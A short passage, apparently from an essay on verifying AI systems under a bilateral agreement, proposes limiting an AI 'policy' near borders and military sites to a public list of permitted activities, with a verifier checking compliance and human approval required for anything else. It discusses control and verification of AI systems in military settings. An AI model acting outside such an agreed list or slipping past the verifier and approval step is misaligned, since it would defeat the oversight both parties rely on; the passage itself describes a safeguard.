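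The two sides could restrict the policy instead. They might agree on a public list of permitted activities near borders and military sites, with advance notice for anything unusual, such as a large convoy or a planned power cut. The verifier would check that the policy keeps to the list. The armed forces would still have to tell their commanders what was on the list, and any other action by the policy would have to wait for human approval.
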